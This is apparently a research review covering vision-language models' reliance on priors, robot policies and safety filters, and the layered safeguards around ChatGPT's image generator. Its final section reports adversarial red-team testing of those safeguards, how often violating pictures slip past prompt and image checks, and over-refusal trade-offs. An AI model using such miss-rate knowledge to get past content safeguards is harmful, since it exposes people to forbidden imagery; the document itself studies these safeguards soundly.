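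These scores are out of date, but the comparison between model sizes is still useful. In two open model families, the larger version gave the familiar wrong answer more often. A later benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, tested one of the same pairs and found the opposite.

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, built ViSiP-Bench from 4,500 questions about pictures of things that are rare but real, such as a square watermelon. They argue that earlier tests wrongly assumed every model has the same expectations. When they compared models, the expected answers agreed less than 80% of the time. They therefore ask each question first without the picture, to find out what that model would say by default, and then with it. They define the *prior adherence rate* as

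(times the model repeats its default answer with the picture present) / (questions on which its default answer was wrong)

The table gives the share of familiar wrong answers in the first test and the prior adherence rate in the second, and lower is better for both measures.

| Family and sizes | Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, 12 and 124 billion | Vo and colleagues | 59.0% | 72.3% |
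| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 72 billion | Vo and colleagues | 52.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 72 billion | Ma and colleagues | 55.4% | 37.0% |
| InternVL3.5, 2 and 38 billion | Ma and colleagues | 51.5% | 30.0% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence against scale than they appear. Accuracy in that test hardly changed with size, rising from 12.2% to 13.6% for Pixtral and falling from 16.6% to 13.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. The larger models gave the familiar wrong answer more often, mostly in place of other errors, which fell from 29% to 14% in Pixtral and from 31% to 18% in Qwen2.5-VL.

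Ma and colleagues write that prior adherence does not improve with scale, but their results mostly contradict this. The rate of prior adherence fell with size in all six open model families, except between the two largest InternVL3 models, where it stayed at about 37%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of all 24 models, at 26.0%. Their more cautious point is that in larger models, the picture more often had a large effect on the probability of the correct answer, but the share of questions on which it had almost no effect did not shrink.

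The disagreement may arise because many ViSiP-Bench questions require a model only to recognise something unusual, whereas Vo and colleagues mostly required it to count. But among newer models, larger ones also seem to count better. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of parts, and most of the numbers were small. Accuracy on the unusual pictures rose with model size in three of the four families with several sizes and fell in the fourth, Gemma-3.

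These results favour scale more than the early ones did, but the gap is still large. In *CounterCount*, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the unusual ones, compared with 97.5% for people on the unusual ones. The best model, Gemma-4 with 31 billion parameters, reached 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 47.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna also did worse than the best open models. Alzahrani and colleagues see this as a sign that scale alone is not enough, but the sizes of those two models are not public, and both ran with reasoning switched off.

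### What brings out the familiar answer

In *CounterCount*, 77% of the wrong answers on unusual pictures were the normal number, far more than ordinary miscounting would produce. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the object's name was not the cause. Recognising the object in the picture seems to matter more. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%.

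Models gave the normal number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, such as an animal with three legs, but for only 22% to 36% of pictures with a part added.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested directly whether the models were failing to use evidence they had. In Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, attention to the parts in question was 35% higher when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. But when the researchers marked those parts by hand and increased attention to them, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Unused evidence is therefore part of the problem, but a model that attends to the right place may still miscount what is there.

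Simple warnings have helped about as much. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some pictures had been altered and to count only what they saw, which raised average accuracy to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues gained less than three points by asking models to rely on the image or double-check.

### More reasoning, different results

On GenOlympiad, reasoning before drawing greatly improved the pictures. Reasoning is less dependable when a model has to describe a picture. When Ma and colleagues prompted the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to work step by step, its prior adherence rate rose from 42.7% to 47.7% and its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 43.1%. In the horse example, the model might begin by noting that horses have four legs, and every later step could then build on that.

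Alzahrani and colleagues instead found a small benefit when they switched on the built-in thinking mode of four models. Average accuracy on the unusual pictures rose by 3.8 points. The results may differ because prompting a model to write out steps is not the same as using a mode its developers built for reasoning. Vo and colleagues saw both effects in older reasoning models. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell.

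Reasoning probably helps more when it makes the model look at the picture again. In the test by Vo and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini could use tools to zoom in and crop, but did so for only 30% of questions. It was right 52% of the time when it used them, compared with 25% overall. Because using the tools was optional, some of that difference may come from which questions it used them on.

### Training on exceptions and training to point

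Ma and colleagues had more success with training. Their method, MAPS, first finds a model's strongest expectations, which are cases where it gives one of ten possible answers a probability above 90%. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes 20 true sentences about exceptions to each expectation, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those sentences. For Qwen3-VL, this lowered the prior adherence rate from 42.7% to 35.1% and raised accuracy from 51.3% to 59.0%. Scores on four general tests changed by less than two points. In six other models, the prior adherence rate fell by 3.4 to 8.1 points.

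The training contained no pictures, so it is very unlikely to have taught the models to see better. The gain therefore supports the failed-use explanation, in which the models already had the visual evidence and relied on it more after learning that exceptions exist. However, Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the scenarios behind the benchmark. Ma and colleagues kept the training and benchmark sets separate, but similar exceptions may have appeared in both.

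A more direct method penalised answers that a model would give without the picture. It lowered the rate further, to 32.1%, but also cut the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, from 55.9% to 41.9%. A model's expectations are usually right, and answering other questions depends on them.

MAPS is dedicated control because its purpose is to make answers follow the picture. But it uses ordinary facts about the world, and a developer could add many more of them to general training. That would support the loose claim but not the strict one, because it would change the kind of training data.

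The largest gains in counting came from models trained to point. Moondream, which has 2 billion parameters, marks the position of each object, and software counts the marks. It scored 74.4% on the animals with an extra leg. Molmo can choose whether to point. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 45.8% overall and 83% on the questions where it pointed. With 72 billion, it scored 48.9% overall and 90% where it pointed. A tenfold increase in size therefore mattered much less than whether the model marked the legs before giving a number.

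Pointing helps only if the model can find the right things to mark. Moondream scored 1.8% on rows and columns of altered game boards and 0% on grids of dice and tally marks.

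## Robots: general models and separate controllers

A vision-language model that miscounts an animal's legs gives a wrong answer, but a similar model controlling a robot arm can break a cup or hurt somebody if it misjudges where the cup stands. Robot builders have therefore usually separated the part that decides what to do from the parts that keep motion accurate and safe. General models now do much of the deciding, and researchers disagree about how much of the rest these models can take over.

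### From a camera picture to a moving arm

A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 made the approach well known in 2023. It output movements as tokens, as if they were words. Many newer models generate movements by removing noise step by step, as image generators do.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model runs on robots with two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras. Suppose a user says "put the dishes in the sink" in a kitchen with one dirty cup. The model receives the camera pictures, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It first writes a short subtask as text, such as "pick up the cup". A smaller network called the action expert then takes ten steps to turn random numbers into a sequence of movements.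 The action expert works from the subtask, so if the first stage writes "pick up the plate" instead, the arm will go to the plate. In training, the model learned to give high probability to the movements recorded in demonstrations.

The output consists of target positions for the arms, grippers and lift, plus target speeds for the base, at a rate of 50 per second. A target position is not yet a motor command. For each joint, a simple program called a PD controller calculates how hard the motor should turn:

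torque = K_p·(q* − q) + K_d·(q̇* − q̇)

Here q* is the target angle, q is the actual angle, and the dotted symbols are the corresponding speeds. If the elbow is 0.1 radians short of its target and K_p is 50 newton-metres per radian, the first term gives a torque of 5 newton-metres towards the target. The second term damps the motion so that the arm does not swing past the cup. If the model gives a hand position instead of joint angles, another program works out the angles first.

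Many robots have further layers of control. A force limit in the gripper keeps it from crushing the cup, whatever the model commands. A speed limit keeps the arm from swinging too fast towards the sink, and a collision checker compares the planned path with a map of the surroundings and stops the arm before it hits the tap. Not every system has all of these. Black and colleagues added no path planning or collision detection to π0.5, so avoiding the tap depended entirely on the model's commands.

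PD controllers count as dedicated control because their only purpose is to move a joint to a target angle. Even a robot that its makers call end-to-end relies on them. The dispute is about the layers that choose and check those targets.

### More homes and better labels

Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock homes that were not in the training data. Each version received the same number of different examples, so the experiment measured the effect of variety rather than the amount of data. Average performance on four chores, including putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Training on more locations also made the robot better at picking up the object named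 in the instruction, though progress was slower for kinds of objects that were not in training.

The data from the 104 locations was not enough by itself. In the first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other robots and captioned web pictures. Performance was significantly worse without these sources, even for a model trained on data from the test homes. Removing only the web data made no clear difference to how well the robot did chores, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects. These results are good evidence for the loose claim that general training brings control, but little evidence for or against the strict one, because the researchers varied the mixture of data and not the size of the model.

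*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with about 5 billion parameters. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, it folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which the company had collected no laundry data, and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had never folded shirts with that robot either, succeeded in 80.6%. The researchers acknowledge that with so much training data, they cannot be sure which tasks are really new.

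Their most informative experiment on scale used demonstrations of laundry folding. They ranked the demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on all of them, both with and without labels recording each demonstration's speed, quality and mistakes. The robot kept improving with more data when the labels were included, but without them more data could make it worse, because the added demonstrations were slower and sloppier and nothing marked which ones to imitate. When the trained robot is in use, its software sets the labels to the highest quality, no mistakes and a fast pace.

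The labels are a form of dedicated control, since they let a user choose how the robot performs a task. In this experiment, whether more data helped depended on the labels. An advocate of scale can reply that the experiment did not test quantity alone, because the quality of the data fell as the quantity rose. But robot developers may have to accept lower-quality data to get more of it. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, point out that expert demonstrations are very expensive to collect. They see generated video as a possible substitute, though video models still follow instructions poorly and produce physically impossible footage.

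π0.7 can also take pictures as instructions. A separate image generator draws what the scene should look like a little later, and the robot moves to match the drawing. This mattered most when an instruction went against habit. The training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, and the company had collected no examples of the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the generated pictures were critical for success. The habit resembles that of the vision-language models that answer "4" for a five-legged animal.

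### Skills a robot has but does not use

A robot that picks up a plate when asked for a cup may still be able to pick up cups. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) tested this with π0.5 and three other policies, which are programs that choose a robot's actions. On simulated household tasks, π0.5 succeeded 96.4% of the time when the language of the instruction changed, but only 26.0% when the task changed. A policy that ignored the instruction and did what was usual in each scene would show the same pattern.

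The researchers left the policy's weights unchanged and added learned offsets to its internal description of the movement at every step of noise removal:

h ← h + Σ αₖ·bₖ

Each offset bₖ shifts the gripper in a consistent way, whatever the scene. The software sets the strengths αₖ to move the gripper closer to a target position. A person can supply the target by clicking on the cup in the camera image, or a vision-language model can point to it. On a real arm, this raised the score from 32% to 79%.

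Steering of this kind can only make existing movements more or less likely, so the improvement means that the policy could already make many of the right movements but was making others instead. This is a steerability gap like the ones in image generators. Wrong targets explain only some of the policy's failures, though. On a hard set of simulated tasks, success rose from 5.3% to only 20.6%, even though the simulator supplied the exact positions. Like the controller in *AROMA*, the method also needs a correct target from outside.

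### Planning with predicted states

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks robots need a different kind of model. In 2022 he proposed building autonomous systems around a *world model*, which fills in missing information about the present and predicts the results of imagined actions. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), links his argument to the limits of language models. Text carries limited information, and a system trained on it lacks a grounded understanding of the continuous physical world, keeps no lasting record of the world's state and plans poorly over long periods.

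LeCun proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the numbers for a later picture. The model doesn't predict pixels, so it can ignore details such as the glint on a tap. According to *VJEPA* (2026), LeCun wanted predictions at several levels and time scales, so that a system could plan both the next movement and the whole chore.

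*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, put part of this into practice. The researchers first trained an encoder on ordinary video. They then froze it and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. The clips were not labeled with the task or whether it succeeded.

To use the model, a researcher supplies a picture of the desired result, such as the cup at its destination. The software searches for the actions a that minimise

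‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

P is the predictor, s is the position of the robot's hand, and z and z_goal are the encoded current and goal pictures. The search starts with 800 random actions, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples new actions around them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and repeats the search. In this report's terms, the world model comes from general training, while the search is dedicated control.

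*V-JEPA 2* reports tests in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot training data, with ten attempts per task in each. It compares the model with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings and then trained on the same collection of arm data as V-JEPA 2's predictor, which used about 23,000 recordings.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
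|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Picking and placing succeeded more often than grasping, although it includes a grasp. The model received two intermediate pictures as well as the final one for that task, which may have helped, but with only 20 attempts the difference could also be due to chance. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes on the same hardware for Cosmos, a world model that generates video. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked.

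### A scaling law for a robot's predictions

The successor from Meta, described by Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, is the closest thing in robotics to a test of the strict claim. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, and kept the encoder fixed. They measured how far each model's predictions strayed from what really happened over nine steps in unfamiliar scenes. For the best model at each amount of compute C, the error followed

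L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, as in the earlier scaling laws. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the larger models' errors on real-robot data, which were above 0.2, to within about 0.0006. With the published constants, increasing compute tenfold, from 10²² to 10²³ operations, removes about two thirds of the error above E. But E makes up most of the total error that remains, and the researchers conclude that the model is close to saturation with its current training and data.

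Lower prediction error generally meant better control. In a simulated kitchen, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² operations. Models of every size that reached this point began to succeed. On a real arm, models with 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often dropped the object.

Scale did not help with every task at first. When the arm had to reach around an obstacle, a planner with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The models had been trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions, and getting around the obstacle required predicting further. Zholus and colleagues extended this training to ten steps in its last phase and added sharper images. After that, performance rose reliably with compute. The strict claim therefore holds for much of what they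 measured, but this task needed a change in training before scale helped.

Design can matter a lot even in very small models. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy and a world model as one network with about 17 million parameters. The policy proposes actions, and the software refines them using the predicted results. Across ten simulated tasks, the network reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for an earlier JEPA that searched from random actions. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a scene as objects instead of patches, which is closer to what defenders of grounding ask for. It succeeded on 86.1% of simulated arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a better predictor raised its score to 58.3% without any object structure, so the objects explain only part of the gain.

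### Policies and planners on the same tasks

Zholus and colleagues ran π0.5 on the same real arm as their own models. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | one picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | one picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

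π0.5 did best on the hardest task and failed the easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect the reason is that the word "lift" is rare in the arm data on which this version of π0.5 had trained, most of which shows picking and placing. If so, the table mainly shows a failure to follow an instruction. Picking an object up and placing it includes lifting it, so π0.5 evidently had the skill.

The researchers warn against using the table to rank the models, because the models received different training and different kinds of goals. A picture of the finished scene specifies far more than a sentence, just as a pose skeleton specifies more than a caption. To make these pictures, the researchers moved the robot and placed the object by hand, which is impractical for everyday use. π0.7 instead generates its own goal pictures from text.

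Two smaller studies found less difference. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that a compact policy with a built-in world model, trained only on demonstrations of four real-arm tasks, matched π0.5 on average across those tasks. The compact policy did best at pushing a T-shaped block, and π0.5 did best at the longest task, which involved plates and cutlery. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a similar combined model and π0.5 each picked up a banana in about half of ten attempts. Both failed when the target was on a shelf. π0.5 collided with the shelf, while the combined model lifted its arm higher and approached from behind.

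### A speed limit that depends on distance

None of these models guarantees that the arm will not hit something. A *safety filter* is a separate program that checks each command just before the robot carries it out and changes it if necessary. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

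ḣ ≥ −α·h

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted.

Suppose h is the distance d between the robot's hand and a wall, and α is 2 per second. If the hand approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the rule becomes

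v ≤ 2·d

At 0.3 metres from the wall, the hand may approach at no more than 0.6 metres per second. If the policy commands 1 metre per second, the filter reduces it to 0.6, and if the policy commands 0.4, the filter leaves it unchanged. The limit falls in proportion to the distance, so the hand is still at least 0.3·e^(−2t) metres from the wall after t seconds. This minimum is about 4 centimetres after one second and about 5 millimetres after two, and it never reaches zero.

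This guarantee holds for every command the policy might issue, including absurd ones, and no amount of testing can give the same guarantee for a learned policy. But it covers only collisions with the wall, so a filtered robot may still drop the cup or put it in the bin. It also depends on the arm being able to brake as fast as the rule requires, which at 0.3 metres is up to 1.2 metres per second squared.

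The guarantee also depends on measuring the distance correctly. If the cameras place the wall 5 centimetres too far away, the filter allows a speed of 2·(d + 0.05), and the hand can hit the wall at 0.1 metres per second. If they miss the wall, the filter sets no speed limit. The filter must also account for moving obstacles. When a person 0.3 metres away walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the hand may approach at only 0.1. A filter that assumes the person is standing still would allow 0.6, and the gap would close at 1.1 metres per second. *VLPSA* (2026) extends filtering to the robot's whole body. Its protection likewise depends on the filter having a complete picture of the surroundings and the robot moving at the commanded velocity.

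### Filters on learned policies

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) compares a vision-language-action policy on its own (first row) with the same policy using one of three filters (other rows). A safe success is a task completed without a collision.

| System | Collisions | Tasks completed | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
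| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | – | 44.90% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

More than half of the unfiltered policy's completed tasks included a collision, so its success rate is a poor measure of how well it was controlled. The multi-link filter cut collisions by more than half with no significant change in task completion. The remaining collisions show how much the assumptions matter. With the filter, the collision rate still averaged 13.17% over six conditions, even under a narrower count that includes only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard.

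Perception seems to be a large part of the difficulty. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested learned filters that received the exact positions of obstacles and others that used images and language. Both kinds reduced collisions, but with images, collision rates stayed high when the robot had to grasp or wipe something. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a camera-based network to imitate a filter that has exact positions. This makes filtering possible with cheap sensors, but the original filter's mathematical guarantee no longer strictly applies because the imitation may be imperfect.

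A filter also has to identify which contacts the user wants. To put the cup in the sink, the gripper must touch the cup and avoid everything else. In tests of *VLPSA*, some failures occurred because the filter blocked contact with the object the policy was trying to pick up. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses one part of the policy's attention to distinguish the target from the obstacles. If the policy has selected the plate instead of the cup, though, a filter that relies on its attention may treat the cup as an obstacle and let the arm grab the plate.

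Better general models could therefore make filters work better by giving them more accurate positions and targets. Filters would still be needed unless the models' error rates became very low. A robot that makes a thousand movements a day and causes a collision in one of every ten thousand would still cause a collision about every ten days.

### "Scaling Is Not Enough"

The most explicit argument in this field against relying on scale is *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models*, a June 2026 perspective article by Wang, Liu and colleagues with a section called "Scaling Is Not Enough". They accept that large video models learn a great deal about how the world looks and moves. But predicting what usually happens next is different from predicting what would happen if a particular robot took a particular action. A model can produce a convincing video of an arm moving a cup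 without representing which parts of the scene the arm can affect, how far it can reach or how hard it can grip.

In their notation, a video model estimates p(future frames | past frames), while a robot needs

p(τ | s, do(a), e)

Here τ is a possible future, s is the present state and e describes the robot's body, sensors and energy supply. The term do(a) means that the robot carries out action a, rather than that a model observes a occurring. The difference matters because recordings mix causes with coincidences. If people in the training videos only reach for empty cups, a model may predict that a cup will be empty because someone is reaching for it.

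The article finds the same gap in three kinds of system. World-model agents generate possible futures but often don't reject physically impossible ones. Robot policies such as RT-2 and π0 can act, but their abilities remain tied to their demonstrations. Generated worlds can look right, but that doesn't show that a given robot could act in them safely. Wang and colleagues propose a four-stage loop. A model generates varied futures, ties them to the robot's body, checks them under changed conditions, and condenses those that pass into a few quantities useful for decisions, which then guide the next round.

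The article contains no experiments, and *RoboJEPA* is fairly strong evidence against part of its argument. The RoboJEPA model takes the robot's actions as input, and its predictions and real-world success both improved with compute. The argument therefore holds against scaling up passive video, but is much weaker against scaling up recordings of robots acting. π0.7's shirt folding on an unfamiliar robot also suggests that skills are less tied to one body than is assumed in the article. However, RoboJEPA's largest model still failed at nearly three quarters of its pick-and-place attempts, and the checking stage proposed in the article is much like the collision checks that safety filters already perform.

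Its proposed measure of success needs revision. The score for handling changed conditions is performance under those conditions divided by performance under normal ones. A robot that puts the cup in the sink 10% of the time in both a familiar kitchen and a new one would get a perfect 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time in the familiar kitchen and 72% in the new one would get 0.8.

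## Safeguards around ChatGPT's image generator

OpenAI has put safeguards around ChatGPT's image generator that do for pictures roughly what safety filters do for a robot's movements.

Control has so far mostly meant that users get what they ask for. It can also mean that the system refuses to make forbidden pictures, such as a sexual picture of a real person, however cleverly someone asks. In *GenCtrl*'s terms, user control requires at least one prompt for each legitimate picture, while refusal requires that no prompt produce a forbidden one. Testing a sample of prompts can't establish that no such prompt exists, because a determined user may try prompts outside the sample.

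### Why better generators can be harder to restrain

An image generator that follows instructions better also follows harmful instructions better. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight open image models 6,432 prompts for risky pictures, in categories such as violence, theft and copyrighted logos. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two pictures contained the risky content. The success rate was 79.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 90.3% for HiDream, which they rank as the most capable of the eight. For theft, where the picture has to show who is doing what to whom, the rate was 72.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 95.5% for HiDream.

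Capability alone does not determine how often a model generates harmful images, though. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated explicit pornography in 97.6% of attempts, while the more capable PixArt did so in only 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues think developers tend to focus on preventing pornography and neglect other risks.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found a similar trend over time. They ran 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on a mostly adversarial set of prompts, and the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. They caution that this doesn't necessarily mean safeguards weakened, because more capable and realistic models produce higher measured rates anyway. However, models that make realistic safe pictures don't always make realistic harmful ones. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people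 rated 63.3% of FLUX.1-dev's safe pictures as clearly realistic, compared with 30.9% of its harmful ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they rated only 1.7% of the harmful pictures as clearly realistic.

Images 2.0 can draw dense, accurate infographics, so OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help, a risk that would have been much smaller if the generator garbled its labels.

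### The layers around Images 2.0

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a politician and asks ChatGPT to show him taking a bribe. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card, the request has to pass several checks:

- Before anything reaches the image generator, safety classifiers decide whether the request violates policy. If so, ChatGPT refuses.
- A *safety reasoning model*, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then examines all the text and pictures going into the generator, including the uploaded photograph.
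- After the generator has finished, the same safety model examines the new picture and can block it before the user sees it.

OpenAI also looks for patterns of biological misuse afterwards and suspends some accounts. Every picture carries an invisible watermark and a record of its origin, which can help people recognise a fake but don't prevent harmful pictures from being made.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by writing prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, letting the generator draw them, and working out which pictures the safeguards would have caught. An automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide whether each picture violated policy. The table compares the instant mode with the thinking mode, which plans a picture before drawing it.

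| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both checks | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two checks complement each other well. In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violating pictures that the image check missed. That is 69%, not far below the 77% it caught overall.

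Thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures than instant mode. OpenAI attributes this to training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Yet the share of pictures that would have reached the user hardly changed, because the checks missed 12.5% of the violating pictures in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. At instant mode's miss rate, thinking mode's final share would have been about 0.26%. The training probably removed mostly blatant violations, which the checks would have caught anyway, and left the ambiguous ones. Adding up the benefits of two safeguards measured separately would therefore overstate their combined benefit.

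These figures come from prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users see one. They also depend on the grader, because if it misses the same kinds of violations as the safety model, those pictures count as safe.

### Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes mostly the same layers, with some additions. A language model now checks requests before they reach the generator. The system also examines an uploaded picture and the prompt together, which matters when an edit is harmful but neither the picture nor the prompt looks harmful alone.

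OpenAI tested the two versions of the new generator, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. Pictures that violated policy would have reached the user in 1.09% of cases for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The Images 2.0 figure is almost twice what it was in April, presumably because the prompts or the grading had changed, so results from the two cards are not comparable.

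The share of prompts that produced safe pictures rose slightly, from 75.2% for Images 2.0 to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare. This time the differences from Images 2.0 were significant. Evidently, a more capable generator isn't necessarily more harmful, at least when its maker is also working on safety.

Safety depends on blocking much more for some subjects than for others. For political prompts, Sunburst drew a safe picture 90.4% of the time and the safeguards blocked 9.2%. For sexual prompts, it drew a safe picture only 10.4% of the time and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. Unsafe pictures got through for the remaining 0.52% of sexual prompts, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages fit a sample of 193 prompts, so the difference may be only one picture against four.

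### Missed violations and wrongful refusals

Neither card reports how often the safeguards refuse a legitimate request. In its March 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) had tracked both these mistaken refusals and the violating images that the safeguards missed. Without the rate of mistaken refusals, the results are hard to judge, because a system that refused every request would get a perfect score for never showing a violating image.

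A safety classifier typically scores each request or picture, and the company chooses the score above which the system blocks it. The numbers below are invented and assume 100 requests that violate policy and 9,900 that are legitimate.

| Setting (invented numbers) | Violations missed | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| Medium | 8 | 99 | 52% |
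| Strict | 2 | 693 | 88% |

The medium setting refuses only 1% of legitimate requests, but more than half of its refusals are wrong, because legitimate requests are so much more common. The best setting depends on how bad each error is. If a missed violation is k times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the total cost is

cost = k × (violations missed) + (legitimate requests refused)

For k = 10, the totals are 210, 179 and 713, so the medium setting is best. For k = 100, they are 2,010, 899 and 893, so the strict setting is slightly better than the medium one. A company might reasonably be strict about sexual pictures of children and lenient about political satire.

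According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools. Even if the safeguards wrongly refused only one request for every thousand pictures created, there would be about 4 million wrongful refusals a week.

*OVERT* (2025) tested five image models and found that those that rejected more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused almost no prompts of either kind. But DALL-E 3 had a better balance than the others, so the trade-off isn't fixed. Changing a classifier's threshold only reduces missed harmful prompts or wrongful refusals by increasing the other, while a classifier that interprets requests more accurately can reduce both. General training can therefore improve refusals even if the safeguards stay separate.

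### Do larger models refuse more reliably?

*Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models refused harmful instructions, such as a request for a scam email, when they were paired with internet memes. In the InternVL2.5 family, the refusal rate rose from 42.9% at 1 billion parameters to 68.4% at 38 billion. In Qwen2.5-VL, it rose from 17.5% at 3 billion to 79.5% at 32 billion. In LLaVA-1.5, it barely rose, from 9.6% at 7 billion to 12.3% at 13 billion.

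The larger models refused more harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. All the models refused at most 3% of harmless requests, and the largest InternVL and Qwen models refused almost none. Size also reduced a weakness specific to pictures. Adding a meme to the same harmful instruction lowered the smallest Qwen model's refusal rate by 44 percentage points, but the largest model's by only 11. In the WhatIfVis tests, by contrast, the gap between text and pictures had widened with size.

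This is encouraging for advocates of scale, but Lee and colleagues compared finished models, and their makers may have given the larger ones more or better safety training. To isolate the effect of size, somebody would have to train vision-language models of several sizes with the same recipe, including the same safety examples.

Friedrich and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of this kind, though with image generators. They trained one design from scratch at two sizes and gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them adversarial.

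| Unsafe pictures in training | Unsafe output, 1.2 billion parameters | Unsafe output, 3.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 16.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 19.7% |

Tripling the model's size made almost no difference, and neither did adding more data of the same kind. With 1.2% of training pictures unsafe, the smaller model's rate was 21.5% after training on one million pictures and 20.6% after eight million. The share of unsafe pictures mattered much more, and the rate rose to 26.4% when that share was 9.6%. On ordinary prompts, the rate stayed around 1% in every case.

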